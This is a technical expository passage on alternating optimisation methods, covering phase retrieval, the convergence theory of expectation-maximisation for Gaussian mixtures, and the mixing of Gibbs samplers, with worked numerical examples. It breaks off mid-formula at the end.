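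This trap is possible because the function has a sharp crease where $x=y$. If a jointly convex function is smooth, its slope at a partial minimum is zero in both the $x$ and $y$ directions, so its gradient is zero and convexity makes the point a global minimum. If a smooth function is only biconvex, its gradient is still zero at a partial minimum, but the point may be a saddle or a spurious optimum.

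### Distributions instead of points

Csiszár and Tusnády carried the geometric argument over to probability distributions in 1984. They replaced squared distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

and alternated between choosing the best $P$ from one family and the best $Q$ from another. If both families are convex, the divergence falls to its global minimum from any start that gives every outcome some probability.

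In a latent-variable problem, the first family contains every joint distribution of data and latent variables that agrees with the observed data. This family is always convex, because an average of two such distributions also agrees with the data. The second family contains the joint distributions that the model can produce. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between the two families.

Sometimes the second family is convex too. Suppose a bag holds two kinds of coin, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and someone repeatedly draws a coin, tosses it and puts it back. The only unknown is the share of the first kind. If 70% of the tosses are heads, the right share is 0.75. Starting from 0.5, the alternating procedure gives 0.66, 0.715 and 0.736, and it converges to 0.75 from any start strictly between 0 and 1. If it starts at 0, it stays there, because a share of 0 rules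 out the first kind of coin.

The guarantee usually fails when the distribution within each group also has to be estimated. In the medical-test model, results are independent among the sick. In one version of the model, each of two tests is positive for 90% of sick people, and in another, each is positive for 10%. In an equal average of the two versions, both tests are positive for 41% of the sick, while independence would require 25%. The average is therefore outside the model family, so the family is not convex. Most latent-variable models of practical interest also form non-convex families.

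### Recovering lost phases

Phase retrieval is the best-studied case of alternating projections between sets that are not both convex. Detectors in X-ray crystallography and microscopy record the strength of a wave but not its phase, its position within the cycle. In the standard formulation, $x_0$ is an unknown vector of $n$ complex numbers, the vectors $a_1,\dots,a_m$ are known, and the data are

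$$b_k=|\langle a_k,x_0\rangle|.$$

The missing phases are the latent variables. If they were known, finding $x_0$ would take only linear algebra, and they are trivial to compute from $x_0$.

Gerchberg and Saxton published their procedure in 1972 for a wave whose strength has been measured in two planes, linked by a Fourier transform. The user attaches random phases to the amplitudes measured in the first plane and computes the resulting wave in the second. There the user keeps the computed phases, substitutes the measured amplitudes, transforms back, and does the same in the first plane. For general measurements, the update becomes

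$$z_{t+1}=A^{\dagger}\big(b\odot\mathrm{phase}(Az_t)\big),$$

where the rows of $A$ are the measurement vectors, $\mathrm{phase}$ rescales each complex number to size one, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $A^\dagger$ finds the least-squares fit. This is a projection onto the set of vectors with the measured sizes, followed by a projection onto the subspace of vectors of the form $Az$. The first set is not convex: 1 and −1 both have size one, but their midpoint does not.

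An example with real numbers, where a sign replaces the phase, shows how the procedure stagnates. Two unknown numbers each have size 1, and their sum has size 2, so the only answers are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If the starting guess is (2, −1), with sum 1, the signs are plus, minus, plus, and the procedure sets the three values to 1, −1 and 2. No pair of numbers fits all three values, and the closest pair is (1.67, −0.33), with sum 1.33. The signs have not changed, so the procedure is stuck. The same happens from any start with two numbers of opposite sign, and half of all starting directions are of this kind. If the data also include the size of the difference, which is 0, these stuck points disappear, and every start reaches a correct answer within two passes.

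Convergence is also uncertain in real applications. According to *Towards solar many-line inversions* (2026), Gerchberg and Saxton claimed without a formal proof that the error always settles, even if the procedure misses the desired solution. *Ray Optics Approach to Holography* (2025) notes that the procedure can fail to converge even when a solution exists. The limited guarantees for such sets require, roughly, that the sets do not meet at too small an angle, since the small angle that only slowed convergence for the two lines can prevent it here.

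### Good starts and random starts

Stronger theorems assume that the measurement vectors are random, with independent Gaussian entries. The data then determine $x_0$, apart from one overall phase, once $m\ge 4n-4$. An algorithm may still fail to find $x_0$, and for four decades nobody had a global guarantee for this algorithm.

Netrapalli, Jain and Sanghavi (2013), in *Phase Retrieval using Alternating Minimization*, supplied the first by choosing the start with care. Measurement vectors that point roughly along $x_0$ tend to give larger readings, so the matrix

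$$\frac1m\sum_k b_k^2\,a_ka_k^*$$

is stretched along $x_0$, and its leading eigenvector is a good first guess. From this "spectral" start, their method reaches accuracy $\epsilon$ with about $n\log^3 n\,\log(1/\epsilon)$ measurements. The proof needs fresh measurements at every pass, however, so that the current guess is independent of the data used to improve it. Netrapalli and colleagues concede that this is often impractical, and their own experiments worked better when they reused the data. In those experiments, the spectral start halved the number of measurements needed compared with a random start.

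*Phase retrieval with random Gaussian sensing vectors by alternating projections* (Waldspurger, 2016) removed the need for fresh data at every pass. With a refined spectral start and $m\ge Mn$ for some constant $M$, the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each pass, except with a probability that falls exponentially in $m$. Near the truth, an error in $\langle a_k,z\rangle$ can affect its magnitude or its phase. The first projection replaces all the magnitudes with the measured ones, which removes about half of the squared error, and the second removes a similar share. With very many measurements, each pass therefore roughly halves the error, as alternating projections between two lines at 45° would. One step of the proof assumes 20,000 measurements per unknown, well above what is used in practice.

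Waldspurger also ran the procedure from random starts, 3,000 times for each combination of $n$ and $m$. It again succeeded once $m$ was a large enough multiple of $n$, though a different one. She found signs of false solutions that attract nearby starts, but their basins seemed tiny. She conjectured that a random start is enough when $m\ge Cn$. An extended version of her paper proves success with about $n^2$ measurements from any start that is not almost perpendicular to the truth. Zhang (2018), in *Phase Retrieval by Alternating Minimization with Random Initialization*, lowered the requirement for random starts to about $n^{1.5}$, ignoring logarithms. The conjecture was still open in *Lecture notes on non-convex algorithms for low-rank matrix recovery* (2021).

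Stronger guarantees have since been proved for close relatives of the procedure. *On the conditional equivalence of phase retrieval algorithms* (2026) shows that the Gerchberg–Saxton updates are gradient steps of length one on two losses, each measuring the amplitude mismatch at one plane. *Convergence Analysis of Reshaped Wirtinger Flow with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent on a loss of this type works from a random start with only slightly more than $n$ measurements, up to logarithmic factors. A random guess is almost perpendicular to the truth, with a correlation of about $1/\sqrt n$. Each step increases the tangent of its angle above the perpendicular by at least a fixed factor, so about $\log n$ steps bring it close. The result covers only real-valued signals and uses fresh blocks of data during these early steps.

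Changing the objective can remove spurious local minima. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Solving phase retrieval with random initial guess is nearly as good as…*, prove that a smoothed amplitude loss has none when $m\ge Cn$. The data therefore do not make such minima unavoidable.

The sharpest result is for approximate message passing, an alternating method that subtracts a correction at each step so that its errors behave like fresh random noise. Chen, Shen and Xu (2026) analyse it for real-valued signals, without fresh data at each step, in *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval*. With $\delta$ measurements per unknown, each early step multiplies the correlation with the truth by about $\sqrt{2\delta}$, so the correlation grows only if $\delta$ exceeds 0.5. If $\delta$ is above roughly 1.13, the method gets as close to the truth as desired in about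 $\log n$ steps. Between 0.5 and 1.13, it converges to an only partly correct answer, whose correlation with the truth is about 0.92 when $\delta$ is just below 1.13.

All these guarantees for random starts assume Gaussian measurement vectors, and the message-passing method is also tuned to them. Crystallographers and microscopists work mostly with Fourier measurements, which are far more structured, so they can't assume that the basins of false solutions are equally small.

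## Expectation-maximisation: where it is guaranteed to succeed and where it fails

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is the standard method for fitting statistical models with latent variables. Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin named it in 1977. At each pass, EM weights every possible value of each latent variable by its probability, whereas alternating projections for phase retrieval commit to one guessed sign or phase per measurement. EM reaches the right answer from almost every start for some models, but almost always fails from a random start for others.

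### Why the likelihood never falls

The likelihood of a parameter setting $\theta$ is the probability, or probability density, that the model with that setting gives to the observed data. EM looks for the setting with the highest likelihood. If $x$ is the data and $z$ the latent, then

$$\log p_\theta(x)=\log\sum_z p_\theta(x,z).$$

The sum inside the logarithm ties all the parameters together, which usually makes direct maximisation hard, so EM works on a lower bound instead. Take any distribution $q(z)$ over the values of the latent. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

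$$\log p_\theta(x)=\log\sum_z q(z)\frac{p_\theta(x,z)}{q(z)}\;\ge\;\sum_z q(z)\log\frac{p_\theta(x,z)}{q(z)}=F(q,\theta).$$

Since $p_\theta(x,z)=p_\theta(z\mid x)\,p_\theta(x)$, the bound also equals

$$F(q,\theta)=\log p_\theta(x)-D\big(q\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\big),$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence. The gap closes when $q$ is the posterior, the distribution of the latent given the data.

The E-step (for expectation) holds the current parameters $\theta_t$ fixed and sets $q_t(z)=p_{\theta_t}(z\mid x)$. The M-step (for maximisation) holds $q_t$ fixed and chooses the $\theta_{t+1}$ that maximises $F(q_t,\theta)$. Together they give

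$$\log p_{\theta_{t+1}}(x)\;\ge\;F(q_t,\theta_{t+1})\;\ge\;F(q_t,\theta_t)=\log p_{\theta_t}(x).$$

The first inequality holds because $F$ is a lower bound at every $\theta$, the second because the M-step maximised $F$, and the equality because the E-step made the bound exact at $\theta_t$. This is the alternating minimisation of divergences from the previous section with the sign reversed. The M-step doesn't have to find the maximum, since any $\theta_{t+1}$ that raises $F$ preserves the chain. The 1977 theorem covers this looser version too, as *Does GEM converge to MLE under Wu’s conditions?* recounts.

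For a mixture of bell curves with equal shares, standard deviation 1 and unknown centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_M$, the E-step computes each point's degree of membership in each group,

$$w_i(x)=\frac{e^{-(x-\mu_i)^2/2}}{\sum_j e^{-(x-\mu_j)^2/2}},$$

and the M-step moves each centre to the average of all the points, weighted by their membership:

$$\mu_i^{\text{new}}=\frac{\sum_n w_i(x_n)\,x_n}{\sum_n w_i(x_n)}.$$

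K-means is the version of EM in which every membership is 0 or 1. On the five measurements −4, −2, −0.1, 1.5 and 2.5, k-means started from centres at −0.1 and 2.5 leaves the point −0.1 in the wrong group. From the same start, EM moves the centres to −1.67 and 2.04, then to −2.20 and 1.76, and ends at −2.94 and 1.31, close to the best k-means solution. The right-hand group's share of the point −0.1 is 3%, 26% and 62% in the first three passes and ends at 95%. Partial memberships let the centres and the assignment change together gradually. But EM's improvement over k-means depends on the assumed spread. If the model assumes a standard deviation of 0.2, nearly every membership is close to 0 or 1, and EM gets stuck where k-means did.

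### What a rising likelihood leaves open

As with other alternating methods, steady improvement does not guarantee that EM reaches the maximum or that its parameters converge. Dempster and his colleagues sketched a convergence analysis in 1977, but the encyclopedia article *Expectation–maximization algorithm* describes it as flawed and credits Wu's *On the Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm* (1983) with a correct one.

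Wu proved that every limit point of EM is a stationary point of the likelihood if the joint model of data and latents belongs to a curved exponential family, a large class that includes most textbook distributions, and the parameters range over a closed and bounded set. A limit point is a value that EM's estimates keep coming back to, as closely as anyone likes. The result applies widely but is modest, because a stationary point, where the slope is zero in every direction, could be the global maximum, a spurious optimum or a saddle point. Wu also proved that if the likelihood has a single peak and a smoothness condition holds, EM converges to that peak from any starting point. Mixture models rarely meet the single-peak condition, because relabelling the groups produces several equal peaks.

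The first of these theorems does not show that the parameters converge, because a sequence can have more than one limit point. *Convergence of the EM algorithm via proximal techniques* (2026) gives fairly general conditions under which they do, with an error after $k$ passes of at most a constant times $k^{-\rho}$ for some positive $\rho$. EM usually converges faster than this worst-case bound, at a linear rate, which means that each pass cuts the error by at least a fixed factor.

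### Two balanced groups

Stronger guarantees come from studying one model at a time. Suppose half the data come from a normal distribution with mean $-\theta$ and half from one with mean $\theta$, both with variance 1. The researcher knows everything except $\theta$ and starts with a guess $\lambda$. With unlimited data, the E-step gives a point $x$ membership $e^{\lambda x}/(e^{\lambda x}+e^{-\lambda x})$ in the right-hand group. The M-step then averages $x$ times the difference between its two memberships, and this difference is $\tanh(\lambda x)$. The whole pass is

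$$\lambda'=\mathbb{E}\big[x\tanh(\lambda x)\big].$$

This update has three fixed points, $-\theta$, 0 and $\theta$. The first and last are the same answer with the labels swapped. Zero is the degenerate solution: the two centres have merged, every point belongs equally to both groups, and the latent carries no information. When $\lambda$ is small, $\tanh(\lambda x)\approx\lambda x$, so

$$\lambda'\approx\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]=(1+\theta^2)\lambda.$$

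The factor is greater than 1, so EM moves away from zero. For $\theta=2$ the factor is 5, and starting from 0.01, the successive estimates are 0.05, 0.25, 1.07, 1.93 and 2.00. Only a start at exactly zero stays there. With data in several dimensions, $\lambda$ and $\theta$ become vectors, and EM fails only from starts exactly perpendicular to $\theta$, which a random draw almost never produces.

*Statistical Convergence of the EM Algorithm on Gaussian Mixture Models* (Zhao, Li and Sun, 2018) credits Xu, Hsu and Maleki (2016) and Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2017) with working out the global behaviour of EM for two equally weighted Gaussians. EM succeeds however close the two groups are, but it takes longer when they are closer. With $\theta=0.1$, each pass multiplies a guess near zero by only 1.01, so a small guess needs about 230 passes to grow tenfold. For a finite sample of $n$ points,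 *Global convergence analysis of mixtures of Exponential densities* (2026) cites a proof that EM converges from a random start with high probability in about $\sqrt n$ passes, up to a constant factor.

Convergence doesn't seem to require Gaussian components. In *On the Behavior of the Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Mixture Models*, Barazandeh and Razaviyayn (2018) prove the same result in one dimension for balanced pairs of Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails. They find the same three fixed points and show that each iteration shrinks the distance to the true parameters by at least a fixed factor. Global results outside Gaussian mixtures are still scarce, according to *Global convergence analysis of mixtures of Exponential densities*, which extends the analysis to exponential distributions.

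### One latent behind many measurements

EM also has a global guarantee for a model with a continuous latent variable. Dagan, Daskalakis and Kandiros (2022), in *EM's Convergence in Gaussian Latent Tree Models*, study Gaussian variables arranged in a tree, where the researcher observes only the leaves. Biologists use such trees to model how traits evolve along a family tree of species. In the simplest tree, a single latent variable affects all the leaves, and leaf $i$ has correlation $\rho_i$ with it, strictly between 0 and 1. Leaves $i$ and $j$ then have correlation $\rho_i\rho_j$.

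EM has degenerate fixed points here too. In one, the latent is uncorrelated with every measurement. In the others, the latent is an exact copy of one measurement. If the measurements' true correlations with the latent are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, one fixed point has correlations 1, 0.48 and 0.40. It reproduces the first measurement's correlations with the other two exactly, but gives a correlation of 0.19 between the second and third, compared with 0.30 in the data.

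Dagan and colleagues prove that EM avoids all of these points and converges to the truth from any start with correlations strictly between 0 and 1. The first part of the proof shows that no other fixed point lies in that range. Let $u_i$ be the current value of $\rho_i$ times the positive weight that the E-step gives to measurement $i$, and let $v_i$ be the true value times the same weight. At a fixed point, every $i$ satisfies

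$$\sum_{j\ne i}u_iu_j=\sum_{j\ne i}v_iv_j.$$

With three measurements, adding two of these equations and subtracting the third gives $u_1u_2=v_1v_2$, and likewise for the other pairs. Since all the numbers are positive, $u$ and $v$ must be equal. For more measurements, the proof uses the fact that a quadratic function with the same value at two points has zero slope halfway between them. The second part shows that EM moves away from the degenerate points whenever it comes near them, which is harder to prove for the copies than for zero.

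The guarantee is weaker when the tree has several latents. Dagan and colleagues prove that the only fixed point with every correlation strictly between 0 and 1 is the true one, but they don't prove that EM reaches it. Their result still gives users a check that is rare in this field, because a run that converges to such a point has found the correct answer, given enough data and the right tree.

### Three groups are enough to fail

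In 2006 Nathan Srebro conjectured that, with unlimited data from any number of equally weighted, round Gaussian clusters, every local maximum of the likelihood is a global one. Jin, Zhang and colleagues disproved this in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (2016) with a counterexample of three clusters on a line.

Jin and colleagues consider three clusters with true centres at $-R$, $R$ and $\gamma R$, where $\gamma$ is large, so two clusters are fairly close together and the third is far away. They prove that for large enough $\gamma$ the likelihood has a local maximum close to the arrangement with one fitted centre at 0, between the near pair, and the other two at $\gamma R$. The centre at 0 can't split in two, so one of the distant centres would have to cross the gap to correct the fit. But almost all the points assigned to that centre are in the distant cluster,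 so the M-step keeps it there.

The loss in likelihood can be as large as anyone likes. For well-separated clusters, the average log-likelihood per data point at this arrangement falls short of the best value by about

$$\frac{R^2-\log 2}{3}.$$

With $R=10$ this is about 33, so the true model makes a typical data set of ten points about $e^{330}$ times more probable. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

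Jin and colleagues also studied random starts, because a bad maximum would matter little if EM seldom reached it. They built a mixture for which the common practice of using $M$ randomly chosen data points as the initial centres almost always fails. Its true centres form two distant clusters, each made up of two smaller clusters, and so on down to single centres. Fitted centres can't cross between clusters at any level, so a cluster that starts with the wrong number of them generally keeps the wrong number.

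Let $P_M$ be the probability of a start that could still succeed. The right half of the centres must land on each side, and both halves must then succeed independently, which gives

$$P_M\le\frac{1}{2^{M-1}}+\frac12\,P_{M/2}^2.$$

The first term covers the case where every centre lands on one side, since the proof doesn't rule out success there. With a starting value of $P_1=1$, the bound is 0.63 for four components, 0.20 for eight, 0.02 for sixteen and 0.0002 for thirty-two. The chance of success falls exponentially in $M$, so a user who relies on restarts needs exponentially many.

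This construction is extreme. With sixteen components, $R$ has to be more than $10^{11}$ standard deviations, and no real data look like that. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for random starts, but we can infer little from it about a typical mixture. Barazandeh and Razaviyayn tested more ordinary mixtures, drawing the true centres at random and running EM from 1,000 starts on 30,000 samples. EM often failed on these too, especially with many components. They also tried a modified EM with a penalty that pulls the average of the fitted centres towards the average of the data. This version recovered the truth in 86% to 91% of runs with three components, depending on the dimension, but in only 2% to 10% with fifteen.

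They chose this penalty because many bad optima have the wrong average. In the example of Jin and colleagues, the data average is $\gamma R/3$, while the three fitted centres average about $2\gamma R/3$. When the groups are known to be equal in size, comparing these two averages is a quick way to check a finished run, though a bad optimum can pass if its errors cancel. The penalty also creates new spurious optima.

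### What the bad optima have in common

The bad optima share a structure. In *Likelihood Landscape and Local Minima Structures of Gaussian Mixture Models*, Chen and Xi (2020) prove that when equally weighted clusters are far enough apart, every fitted centre at a local optimum does one of three things: it sits near the average of several true centres and covers their clusters alone; it sits near one true centre, possibly with other fitted centres; or it covers almost no data. Two fitted centres therefore never jointly cover the same two true clusters.

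For three true centres at $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, a bad optimum must have one fitted centre halfway between two neighbouring true centres and a second on the remaining true centre. The third fitted centre is either also on that true centre or almost unused. These positions are approximate, with errors that shrink exponentially as $\Delta^2$ grows.

As with k-means, a failed run is therefore partly right, and its structure suggests where to look for false mergers, because a merged group is unusually spread out and duplicated centres nearly coincide. The general theorem requires a separation that grows roughly like the seventh power of the number of components, so it doesn't cover overlapping groups. Chen and Xi suspect that when groups overlap, several centres can share several clusters. They also point out that unequal group sizes can add spurious optima.

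### When the highest likelihood is the wrong target

So far the fitted groups have had a fixed spread. If each group can have its own variance, degenerate solutions can have arbitrarily high likelihood. When one group's centre is exactly on a data point and its standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, the density at that point grows without limit, in proportion to $1/\sigma$ in one dimension. A second, broad group keeps the density at all the other points above zero, so once $\sigma$ is small enough, each further tenfold reduction adds about 2.3 to the log-likelihood. The narrow group describes only one data point, so it provides no information about the population.

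A perfect optimiser would find this solution. A user who runs EM on such a model hopes instead for a good local maximum, and usually guards against this solution by giving all the groups the same variance or setting a minimum variance.

With either precaution the problem has a sensible best answer, but finding it can be hard. Tosh and Dasgupta (2018) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians is NP-hard* that getting within a set margin of the highest log-likelihood is NP-hard even for two round clusters. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can do this for every data set in time polynomial in the size of the data.

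The proof turns a good mixture into a good k-means solution. For $n$ points in $d$ dimensions and $k$ groups with a common variance, let $\Phi$ be the k-means objective at the fitted centres, $\Phi_{\text{best}}$ its lowest value, and $G$ the shortfall of the log-likelihood from its maximum. Then

$$\ln\frac{\Phi}{\Phi_{\text{best}}}\le\frac{4\ln k}{d}+\frac{2G}{nd}.$$

Adding coordinates that are zero for every point raises $d$ without changing any distances, so both terms on the right can become as small as the proof needs. An efficient method for mixtures would then solve k-means to a precision already known to be NP-hard to achieve.

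The hardness theorem concerns worst-case data, which need not come from any mixture. Tosh and Dasgupta note that when the data do come from a Gaussian mixture, several algorithms can recover the mixture efficiently under suitable conditions. The theorem does not rule out EM succeeding on such data with some help.

### Better starts

The older guarantees for EM assume a good initial estimate. Zhao and colleagues consider $M$ round clusters in $d$ dimensions, with known weights and a distance of at least $R_{\min}$ between any two true centres. If $R_{\min}$ exceeds a constant times $\sqrt{\min(M,d)}$, and every fitted centre starts within a little less than $R_{\min}/2$ of its true centre, then each pass at least halves the largest error among the centres. With a finite sample, the error keeps shrinking at this rate until it reaches the level of the sampling noise.

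The basin could hardly be larger. If two estimated centres both start midway between two true centres that are $R_{\min}$ apart, they are $R_{\min}/2$ from each, and EM can never separate them because they receive identical memberships at every pass. The required separation, however, looks pessimistic. One version of the theorem requires $R_{\min}$ to be about 95 standard deviations for five clusters in ten dimensions, but in the researchers' simulations with these numbers, 2 standard deviations were enough, and EM reached the noise level after about four passes.

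These theorems assume a suitable start, which another method must find. Options include clustering the data first or using the method of moments, which matches averages, variances and higher statistics of the data to those of the model. *Convergence and Optimality of the EM Algorithm Under Multi-Component Gaussian Mixture Models* (2025) reports that, from a suitable start, EM typically needs more separation between components than moment methods but improves faster with additional data, and that it needs less separation than clustering methods to reach the best rate.

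### Spare components

A newer way to help expectation-maximisation succeed is to fit more groups than the data contain. When the initial centres are random data points, some true cluster may receive none. With ten equal clusters, the chance that every cluster receives a centre is 0.04% with ten starting centres and about 95% with fifty. Covering $m$ equal clusters reliably requires a number of starting centres proportional to $m\log m$.

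Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem based on this idea in *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures*. Gradient EM replaces the full M-step for the centres with one small gradient step. In their version, each iteration also approximately solves a convex problem to reset the groups' weights. If the true clusters are well separated and of similar size, and the number of fitted groups $n$ is at least a constant times $m\log m$, this procedure recovers the true mixture from a random start with high probability. It needs polynomial time and a polynomial number of samples. In the limit, every fitted centre either coincides with a true one or has weight zero. Zhou and colleagues describe this as the first global recovery result for EM or gradient EM beyond two components.

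In experiments with five true clusters, gradient EM got trapped when it fitted five groups but recovered the true mixture when it fitted ten or fifteen. Over 35 runs for each combination of $m$ and $n$, the success rate rose with $n$, and the transition from failure to success roughly followed $m\log m$.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. The distance between clusters must exceed a constant times $\sqrt{dn}$, so adding spare groups raises the required separation. Small clusters also require many random starting centres. A cluster with 1% of the data needs about 300 for a 95% chance that at least one falls in it.

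Spare groups also slow the final approach. In the two-group update, let $\theta=0$, so that two fitted groups share one true cluster. For small $\lambda$ the update becomes

$$\lambda'\approx\lambda-\lambda^3,$$

and the error after $t$ passes is about $1/\sqrt{2t}$. Reaching 0.01 takes about 5,000 passes, and reaching 0.001 takes about 500,000. If the two centres move together, the fit gets worse in proportion to the square of the distance. If they move apart by equal amounts, the fit gets worse only in proportion to the fourth power, which leaves EM with almost no slope to follow.

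Wang, Charisopoulos and Fazel (2026) show in *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures* that a different step length removes most of this delay. A Polyak step moves downhill by the current loss divided by the squared length of the gradient. On the function $y^4$ this gives

$$y-\frac{y^4}{(4y^3)^2}\,4y^3=\tfrac34\,y,$$

so each step removes a quarter of the error however small the error already is. Their method takes several ordinary gradient steps, which bring the centres into the flat valley, then one Polyak step along it, and repeats. Near the solution it converges at a nearly linear rate if the fitted groups around each true centre have the right total weight. If the totals are slightly wrong, the method stalls at a loss proportional to the square of the mismatch. The theory assumes unlimited data, and the experiments approximate this with ten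 million samples from known mixtures, where the lowest possible loss is also known. A user with real data would have to estimate it.

Expectation-maximisation can recover the distribution without recovering its groups, because several fitted groups can share one true cluster. Zhou and colleagues can identify such groups only collectively. Wang and colleagues fitted 20 groups to data from three clusters. After 50 passes, more than three groups typically still had over 1% of the weight each, especially in low dimensions. A user who wants one latent per cluster has to merge the duplicates afterwards, and can't take the number of surviving groups as the number of clusters.

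## Gibbs sampling: convergence to a distribution, not to one answer

EM returns a single setting of the parameters, even when the data support several almost equally well. Bayesian statisticians instead seek the posterior distribution, which combines a prior distribution with the likelihood to give every setting of the unknowns a probability. Gibbs sampling is an alternating method for exploring a posterior. It repeatedly redraws each unknown, or group of unknowns, at random from its distribution given the data and the current values of the others.

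Take the five measurements −4, −2, −0.1, 1.5 and 2.5 again, with two equally likely groups of standard deviation 1. Let the prior for each centre be normal with mean 0 and variance 10, as in an example that Celeux, Kamary and colleagues (2018) give in *Computational Solutions for Bayesian Inference in Mixture Models*. One sweep of the sampler first draws a group for every point, with EM's memberships as the probabilities. It then draws a new centre for each group $g$ from

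$$\mu_g\sim N\left(\frac{\sum_{n\in g}x_n}{n_g+0.1},\;\frac{1}{n_g+0.1}\right),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of points in the group and 0.1 is one divided by the prior variance.

Starting from the centres where k-means got stuck, about −2.03 and 2, the Gibbs sampler moves the point −0.1 to the right-hand group with probability 42%, and it may move the point back on later sweeps. The sampler never settles on one split, but in the long run it spends about 74% of its time at the best k-means split, 22% at the split where k-means got stuck, and 3% at a split with −4 on its own. These percentages are the posterior probabilities of the three splits, which are the output the researcher wants.

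### What has to converge

Since the state keeps changing, convergence can only refer to its distribution. Let $P_t$ be the distribution of the state after $t$ steps and $\pi$ the posterior. The usual measure of the gap between them is the total variation distance,

$$\|P_t-\pi\|=\max_A|P_t(A)-\pi(A)|,$$

the largest disagreement about the probability of any event $A$. The mixing time is the number of steps after which this distance stays below a chosen threshold, usually from the worst possible start.

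With finitely many states, a Gibbs sampler converges to its target distribution from every start if it can reach every state from every other and does not cycle through the states in a fixed rotation. Gibbs samplers meet the second condition because a redraw can return the current value, but they can fail the first. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are bits that are always equal. When both are 1, redrawing either one given the other gives 1, so the sampler never reaches the state where both are 0. Resampling preserves any information that the two variables share perfectly, which prevents the sampler from exploring both states here but is useful for other purposes.

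Both conditions are weak, because they hold even when the bits differ only once in a billion draws, and the sampler then needs about a billion steps to change both bits.

### Alternating projections of functions

With two unknowns, the speed of the sampler has an exact geometric description. Let $f(x)$ be any quantity computed from $x$. If a sweep redraws $y$ and then $x$, the expected value of $f$ after the sweep is

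$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid Y]\;\big|\;X=x\,\big].$$

The inner expectation is the function of $y$ closest to $f$ in mean squared distance, so it is the projection of $f$ onto the space of functions of $y$. The outer expectation projects the result back onto the functions of $x$. Diaconis, Khare and Saloff-Coste (2010) develop this connection in *Stochastic alternating projections*, starting from von Neumann's theorem. If no varying quantity can be computed exactly both from $x$ alone and from $y$ alone, the only functions in both spaces are constants. Repeated sweeps then make $f$ converge to its posterior average, so in the limit the expected value doesn't depend on the start.

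As with two lines, the angle between the spaces sets the speed. Its cosine is the maximal correlation,

$$\rho_{\max}=\sup_{f,g}\,\mathrm{corr}\big(f(X),g(Y)\big),$$

the highest correlation that any function of $x$ can have with any function of $y$. Each sweep multiplies the remaining dependence on the start by at most $\rho_{\max}^2$.

For two normal variables $x$ and $y$ with variance 1 and correlation 0.99, the maximal correlation is also 0.99, so each sweep multiplies the dependence on the starting point by 0.9801. It takes 230 sweeps to bring that dependence below 0.01. The distribution lies along a narrow diagonal ridge, and the sampler can move only parallel to the axes, so each sweep typically changes $x$ by about 0.2. Convergence is slow because of the choice of coordinates. The sum $x+y$ and the difference $x-y$ are independent, so a sampler that redraws these two instead reaches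 the right distribution in one sweep.

The order of updates matters less. *Convergence Rates of Two-Component MCMC Samplers* (Qin and Jones, 2020) proves that alternating between two unknowns converges faster than choosing one at random at each step. In the example, alternation needs 460 single redraws to bring the same factor below 0.01, while an even random choice needs about 919. With more unknowns, a sweep becomes a cycle of projections. *Solidarity of Gibbs Samplers* (2023) shows that if the error shrinks geometrically under one order of updates, fixed or random, it does so under every order, though not necessarily at the same rate.

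### Equivalent copies of the answer

Because the groups' names are arbitrary, the posterior of a mixture with $k$ interchangeable groups consists of $k!$ identical copies, 6 for three groups and 3,628,800 for ten. This makes posterior averages of the groups' parameters meaningless. In the five-point example, both centres have a posterior mean of about −0.65, which is near neither group.

The problem may go unnoticed in a real run because the sampler stays in one copy. A sampler that redraws one label at a time can exchange the names only by passing through assignments in which the two groups have almost the same average or one group is empty. Such assignments explain almost none of the spread in the data. For the five points, the best split reduces the sum of squares from 27.63 to 5.44, which makes it about 66,000 times more probable than an assignment with no reduction. With every measurement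 repeated $N$ times, this factor would be about $66{,}000^N$. Even if all $32^N$ possible assignments lay on the route, their combined probability relative to the best split would fall about 2,000-fold with each further copy of the data. Celeux and colleagues also report that the probability of seeing a switch goes to zero as the sample grows.

Some statisticians welcome this because averages taken within one copy make sense. Celeux and colleagues reply that nothing guarantees the sampler will stay there. If the groups overlap, it may switch to another copy halfway through a run and blend the averages.

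The simplest remedy is to sort the centres in every draw, so that group 1 always has the leftmost centre. This works badly when two groups differ mainly in spread, because their centres may change order from draw to draw. Another method relabels each draw to match a reference draw as closely as possible. A researcher can also report only quantities that don't depend on the group labels, such as the probability that −0.1 and 1.5 belong to the same group, which is 78% in either copy.

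Sometimes the researcher needs all the copies, for example to estimate the total probability of the data under a model. For this, the random permutation sampler shuffles the names at random at the end of each sweep. Celeux and colleagues point out that this works well only if the number of draws is much larger than $k!$.

A second peak is sometimes a worse fit rather than a harmless copy of the first. Celeux and colleagues describe data from two groups with shares of 70% and 30% and centres at 0 and 2.5. Because their model fixes the shares in advance, exchanging the centres changes the fit. The peak near the exchanged position is lower by at least 50 units of log-probability, a factor of more than $10^{21}$, but a sampler that starts near it may still stay there for any realistic number of sweeps.

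### Slow mixing and a theorem that changed sides

Tosh and Dasgupta (2014) proved lower bounds on the mixing time for Gaussian mixtures with a Dirichlet prior, a standard prior for the groups' shares, in *Lower Bounds for the Gibbs Sampler over Mixtures of Gaussians*. A more general theorem shows how sharply mixing times can divide. In *The mixing time of Mean-Field Gibbs-Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes*, Jonasson (2026) studies samplers whose state consists of proportions, such as the share of points in each group. Each step changes these proportions by about $1/n$, where $n$ is the size of the data set, and on average the changes follow a smooth flow. If the flow draws every start towards one point, then under some regularity conditions the mixing time is

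$$\frac{1}{\lambda_1}\,n\log n+O(n),$$

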